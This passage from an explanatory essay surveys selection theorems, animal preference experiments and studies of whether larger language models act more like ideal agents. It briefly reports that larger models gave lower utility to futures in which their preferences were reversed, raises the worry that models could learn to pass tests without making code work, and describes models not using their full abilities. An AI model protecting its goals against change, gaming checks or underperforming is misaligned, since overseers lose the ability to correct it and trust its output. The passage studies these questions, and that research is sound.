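| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Harder questions helped little when the agent had little experience, presumably because its knowledge was poor. An important limitation is that the experiment's designers gave each agent an explicit model to plan with. The extraction method recovered this model from the agent's choices alone, but the designers already knew it was there. A test on agents without a built-in model would give better evidence of whether competence produces one.

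The two theorems also concern different kinds of knowledge. Suppose an agent can predict the damp and mould in a greenhouse an hour from now, given its actions and the present levels. It can pursue any goal involving the two without knowing whether damp affects mould within the same hour. But it would need to know this to cope when someone else dries the air. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

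### How far the theorems reach

All of these results start from a boundary or a goal that a bottom-up theory should explain.

| Result | Boundary it assumes | Goal it assumes | What the agent must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic trades | A set of goods and a trader | Preferences | No cycles, if such trades are common and costly |
| Kelly criterion | A gambler and a bet | Survival or growth | A stake that suits compounding |
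| Good regulator theorem | A regulator and a system | A predictable outcome | One action per state, in the simplest case |
| Wentworth's version | Evidence, summary and hidden state | Many possible tasks | All the relevant probabilities |
| Internal model principle | Environment, plant and controller | Target states | A part that keeps step with the disturbance |
| Richens and Everitt | A list of variables and a decision | A known utility function | An approximate causal model |
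| Richens and colleagues | States and actions | Goals the experimenter supplies | Approximate transition probabilities |

The assumption about goals is hard to avoid. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal both what an agent believes and what it wants. Richens and colleagues' method also requires an agent that accepts new goals. People can give new goals to a robot or a language model, but not to *E. coli*.

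The two most recent theorems are about competence, and they become selection theorems only if something selects for that competence. Richens and colleagues suggest that evolution could have done so. If animals had to solve either-or navigation problems on the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, they would have needed world-models even without complicated social lives or uncertain food supplies. This is possible, but evolution can also produce successful organisms with narrow abilities. *E. coli*, for example, needs to compare the present with the last few seconds, and integral feedback is enough for that. The theorems fit AI systems better, because developers deliberately train those systems on a wide range of tasks.

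Some AI researchers cite the 2025 result in support of their own designs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model trained to simulate environments for other AI agents, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. But as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people use "world model" for different things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean a set of probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's choices. If every sufficiently general agent has this anyway, the theorem alone is no reason to build a separate simulator, although they think it encourages designs with explicit models. They proved the theorem only for environments the agent can fully observe. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims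 in its title to extend the result to partially observable environments.

None of these theorems shows that an agent searches over its model the way AIXI does. Richens and colleagues state that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right first move for every either-or goal would pass their test, just as a bookmaker's odds reveal probabilities even if the bookmaker copied them from someone else.

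A table covering every goal would be impractically large, though. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model needs at most $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ probabilities. The 100 combinations of state and action can form $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, sets, and any of these could be a goal. An agent with limited memory would presumably have to store something like the model and calculate from it. This is a good reason to expect some kind of planning in very general agents, but it relies on a memory limit that the theorem doesn't include.

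Wentworth has been looking for a theorem to close this gap by showing that a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states is very likely searching over an internal model. For now, the best evidence comes from looking inside particular systems. Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, had learned to form plans although its designers hadn't given it a model or a planner. When the researchers altered the plans inside the network, its moves changed to match.

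## Whether more capable systems behave more like ideal agents

The network that learned to plan in Sokoban acquired one part of an ideal agent without anyone building it in. Some supporters of the top-down strategy expect AI systems to become much more like ideal agents as they become more capable, so models of ideal agents should describe them better. They think a superintelligence would resemble AIXI more than it would resemble an amoeba.

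DragonGod, a commenter on MacDermott's *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023), suspected instead that maximising expected utility is "anti-natural" to generally intelligent behaviour in our universe. No intelligence could work in a universe of pure disorder, so any intelligence has to exploit its universe's regularities. Only observation can show which assumptions make our universe easy to learn and which shortcuts work on its common problems. DragonGod therefore expected that theories developed without data would not describe the systems that matter.

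A supporter of AIXI can accommodate some of this by building facts about our universe into AIXI's prior, through the choice of universal Turing machine. AIXI would still maximise expected utility. The shortcuts are harder to accommodate, because an agent with unlimited computation never needs them. But DragonGod offered no evidence that intelligent systems move away from maximising expected utility as they improve.

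### Preferences, goals and success

Resembling an ideal agent could mean having consistent preferences, pursuing a goal or succeeding at tasks, and a system can do any one of these without the others. Someone can rank every restaurant in town consistently and never go to one. A dog can chase cars without ever catching one, and a calculator can add correctly without pursuing a goal.

Success is the easiest to measure, and AI systems have become far more successful, but both sides expect that. A system might improve because it is getting closer to maximising expected utility, or because it has collected more and better rules of thumb, each suited to one kind of problem. Its test scores could be the same either way, just as a fixed table of actions can score almost as well as AIXI. The two sides make different predictions about other observations.

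| Observation | If capable systems approach the ideal | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs of options | Cycles become rarer in every kind of choice | Cycles persist, or disappear only in familiar choices |
| Adding a poor third option | Makes less and less difference | Keeps changing the choice between the other two |
| Remaining mistakes | Mostly serve some goal, perhaps the wrong one | Mostly serve no goal |
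| Use of abilities | The system applies all of them to its goal | The system often leaves some unused |

### A single cell and a third food

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no brain. Parts of the cell that touch food pulse faster, and parts in bright light pulse more slowly. Neighbouring parts influence one another until the whole cell flows in one direction. Bright light damages the mould, so experimenters can make it choose between rich food in the light and poorer food in the dark.

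In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered a slime mould foods in pairs and in threes. Its choices between pairs were transitive, meaning that they fitted a single ranking with no cycles, but adding a third food could change its preference between the other two. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the cells chose 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in the light equally often. When Latty and Beekman added 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is clearly worse than the 3% oatmeal and attracted few cells, about 80% of the cells went to the 3% oatmeal and about 20% to the 5%.

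A cell that gave each food its own utility couldn't do this, even if random noise made the utilities vary between occasions. Whenever the 3% oatmeal has the highest utility of the three foods, it also has a higher utility than the 5% oatmeal, so its share of the choices can't rise above the 50% it had when there were only two foods. The way the cell compares foods must therefore depend on which other foods are present.

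People, bees and birds also change their preferences when a poor option appears. Latty and Beekman wanted to know whether brains were responsible, and the slime mould, which has no brain but shows the same effect, suggests that they aren't. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) argues that organisms in general seem to compare options instead of giving each an absolute value, which would require more or less complete information.

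Physarum can still perform very well. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes an experiment in which a cell explored two strips that offered food at different rates and eventually had to favour one. The experimenters compared its behaviour with ten possible rules. The simplest was to keep moving in the same direction as before. The most complex was the Gittins index, which accounts for the future rewards from exploring and is the only provably optimal method. The cell's behaviour best matched a rule of intermediate complexity, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of rewards already found there. After six rewards on one strip and four on the other, the cell would explore the first with 60% probability. This rule does nearly as well as the optimal one with far less calculation. The result is a clear case of success without ideal reasoning, although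 the problem was very simple.

### Animals with brains

Results are mixed on whether animals with brains have more consistent preferences than a slime mould, as one might expect if greater capability made preferences more consistent.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) let groups of 100 to 200 worms choose between smells and tastes at opposite sides of a dish. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, made up of seven chemicals at various strengths and a blank. In more than 85% of the pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more when each was offered alone. Of the 243 sets of three different chemicals with statistically clear results, 3% formed a full cycle, in which the worms preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

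One of the cycles kept appearing in repeated tests. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can produce a cycle like this even if each member is consistent, because members may rank the options differently. Iwanir and colleagues ruled this out by retesting the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. On the retest, those worms preferred diacetyl. The researchers traced the cycle to particular sensory neurons. A moderate background of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repel the worms instead of attracting them, while a background of trimethylthiazole didn't affect their attraction to diacetyl.

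The type of choice seems to matter a great deal. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) reported in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* that the same species chooses between foods as if it were maximising utility.

Starlings did better in an experiment by Bateson (2002), who gave them options that differed in how much the number of food pellets varied. Overall, she found no cycles in their preferences, and no case where adding an option made the birds choose an existing one more often. A third option did strengthen their preference for their favourite over their second choice, a milder version of what the slime mould did. Groups can also be more consistent than their members. A poor third option affects individual ants, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are sometimes unaffected.

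The slime mould's choices contained no cycles, while the worm's contained a few, and adding a third option swayed the starlings less than it swayed the slime mould. These experiments used different choices, so they can't rank the species. Hemingway (2021), who studied wild bats, points out that the conditions that produce such violations are still poorly understood.

Choices can also look inconsistent because the experimenter has left out part of the animal's problem. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal gaining food at the highest possible rate can break the usual consistency rules, because its current options may disappear or indicate what will be available soon. Suppose a bird can spend the whole day at one bush and get 10 berries, or spend the morning at another and get 6. It should choose the first. If a third bush is added that gives 5 berries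 for half a day's work and will still be there in the afternoon, the bird should spend the morning at the second bush and the afternoon at the third, for a total of 11. Someone who recorded only its first choice would see that adding the third bush made it switch from the first to the second, even though it didn't choose the third.

In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues argue that when neural noise interferes with decisions, people can be more accurate, and so earn more, if they choose intransitively. This is another case where departing further from the ideal can improve a limited agent's performance. It also makes a cycle in an animal's choices weak evidence that the animal is bad at getting what it needs.

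### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

The best evidence for the top-down side comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 language models. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers to get the probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

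They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. Each outcome's utility varies around its own average. Let $d$ be the difference between two outcomes' average utilities, and let $v$ be the sum of their variances. The model should choose the outcome with the higher average with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{v})$, where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are ½, then $d$ and $v$ are both 1, and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

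Utilities of this type fit the models' answers better as the models got larger. Among three outcomes, the chance of a preference cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if each pair were decided by a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election. They also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from an agent that protects its goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

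The top-down side predicts these trends, but the test is fairly easy to pass. All the choices were between two options, so the test couldn't have detected the slime mould's problem. Physarum's choices between pairs of foods were also transitive, and the problem appeared only when a third food was added.

Combining answers from both orders of the options also hides some inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time across the two orders, so the method records it as indifferent. A person who always took the first option would seem much less rational than someone who was indifferent. Forcing a choice has a similar drawback, because a model that would otherwise say it values two outcomes equally has to pick one.

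Consistent answers could also come from consistent training data. If people mostly agree that one outcome is better than another, a model that has learned to predict people's answers will produce a ranking with few cycles, whether or not it pursues any of those outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities became more alike, and suggested that overlapping training data was a cause. They also found evidence of utilities in the models' internal activity, but a model that only predicts people's preferences might also represent those preferences internally.

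One of their results even points away from the ideal. Economists usually treat *exponential discounting* as the consistent way to value later rewards. Each month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so an agent that prefers the later of two payments doesn't change its mind as they get closer. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward delayed by $n$ months is worth a fraction $1/(1+kn)$ of its face value, and the agent can change its mind. With $k = 0.1$:

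| Choice | Sooner payment | Later payment | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 now or \$1,050 in 1 month | \$1,000 | \$955 | Sooner |
| \$1,000 in 12 months or \$1,050 in 13 months | \$455 | \$457 | Later |

An agent that discounts hyperbolically may plan to wait for an extra \$50, then take the \$1,000 when the time comes. People often discount in this way. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between \$1,000 immediately and other amounts after 1 to 60 months. They left out models whose answers didn't give a consistent curve. Among the rest, the hyperbolic formula fitted better as model size increased, while the exponential formula fitted worse. If the pattern holds, models become more like people in this respect, and less like an ideal agent, as they get larger.

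To test whether models act on their preferences, Mazeika and colleagues asked them open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. This is some evidence that the preferences guide other answers, but naming a painting is very different from working towards a goal over many steps.

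### Whether their mistakes are systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. They wanted to test the "hot mess" theory, proposed by their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein in 2023, that more intelligent things behave less coherently. They asked each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one another. For numerical answers, the average squared error is

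$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two models each answer twice.

| | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 84, 86 | 225 | 1 | 226 | 0.4% |
| Large model | 95, 105 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

The large model is much more accurate, but all of its remaining error is inconsistent.

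Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers compared longer-than-usual attempts at the same question or repair with shorter ones. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence even though they succeeded about as often.

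The effect of size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that these networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

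They conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the ideal agent would be a poor guide to how such systems fail. They also argue that very few possible systems of this kind optimise any fixed goal, so nobody should expect a model to become an optimiser without considerable effort. This argument is weak by itself, because very few possible programs play good chess either, and training is an effort to find the rare systems that do well.

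The measurements are stronger evidence, but they show what share of the error comes from variance, not how large the error is. In the table above, the large model is closer to the ideal on bias and total error but further from it on variance. In the Qwen3 tests, larger models had both lower bias and lower variance, and error-incoherence rose on the hardest questions only because variance fell more slowly than bias. A series of models could therefore get steadily closer to perfect performance while its error-incoherence rises to 100%.

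Inconsistent answers also don't imply an inconsistent goal. A student who wants the highest possible mark but has no idea which answer is right might guess A on one attempt and C on the next.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged $E$ attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to $1/E$ and bias stayed the same. For example, if a single attempt has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8, its error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging 32 attempts reduces the variance to 0.25 and error-incoherence to about 11%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

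Their tests also had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives suited these tasks reasonably well. They worry that consistent error could dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. For example, developers might reward a model for code that passes a set of tests when they want code that works. A more capable model could learn to pass the tests more reliably without making the code work, so its mistakes would look more like an ideal agent's pursuit of the wrong goal.

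### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Only the second suggests that it isn't fully pursuing the goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to separate the two. They gave language models tasks such as building a tower from blocks, tested the models on the smaller skills involved, and worked out how well each would do if it used those skills fully.

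Suppose stacking blocks at random gives a tower 50 centimetres high, and a model's skills should let it build one of 90. If it builds one of 70, it has achieved half of the improvement it was capable of. A less skilled model that should reach 60, and does, builds a lower tower but makes full use of its skills.

Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested didn't use their abilities fully. How fully a model used them was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from how well it performed. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. An ideal agent always uses its abilities fully, so these models fell short of the ideal even relative to what they could do.

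All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since trained much more capable models to carry out longer tasks on their own, which may have made them better at keeping to a goal. The studies are therefore more useful for the distinctions they draw than for describing the strongest current systems.
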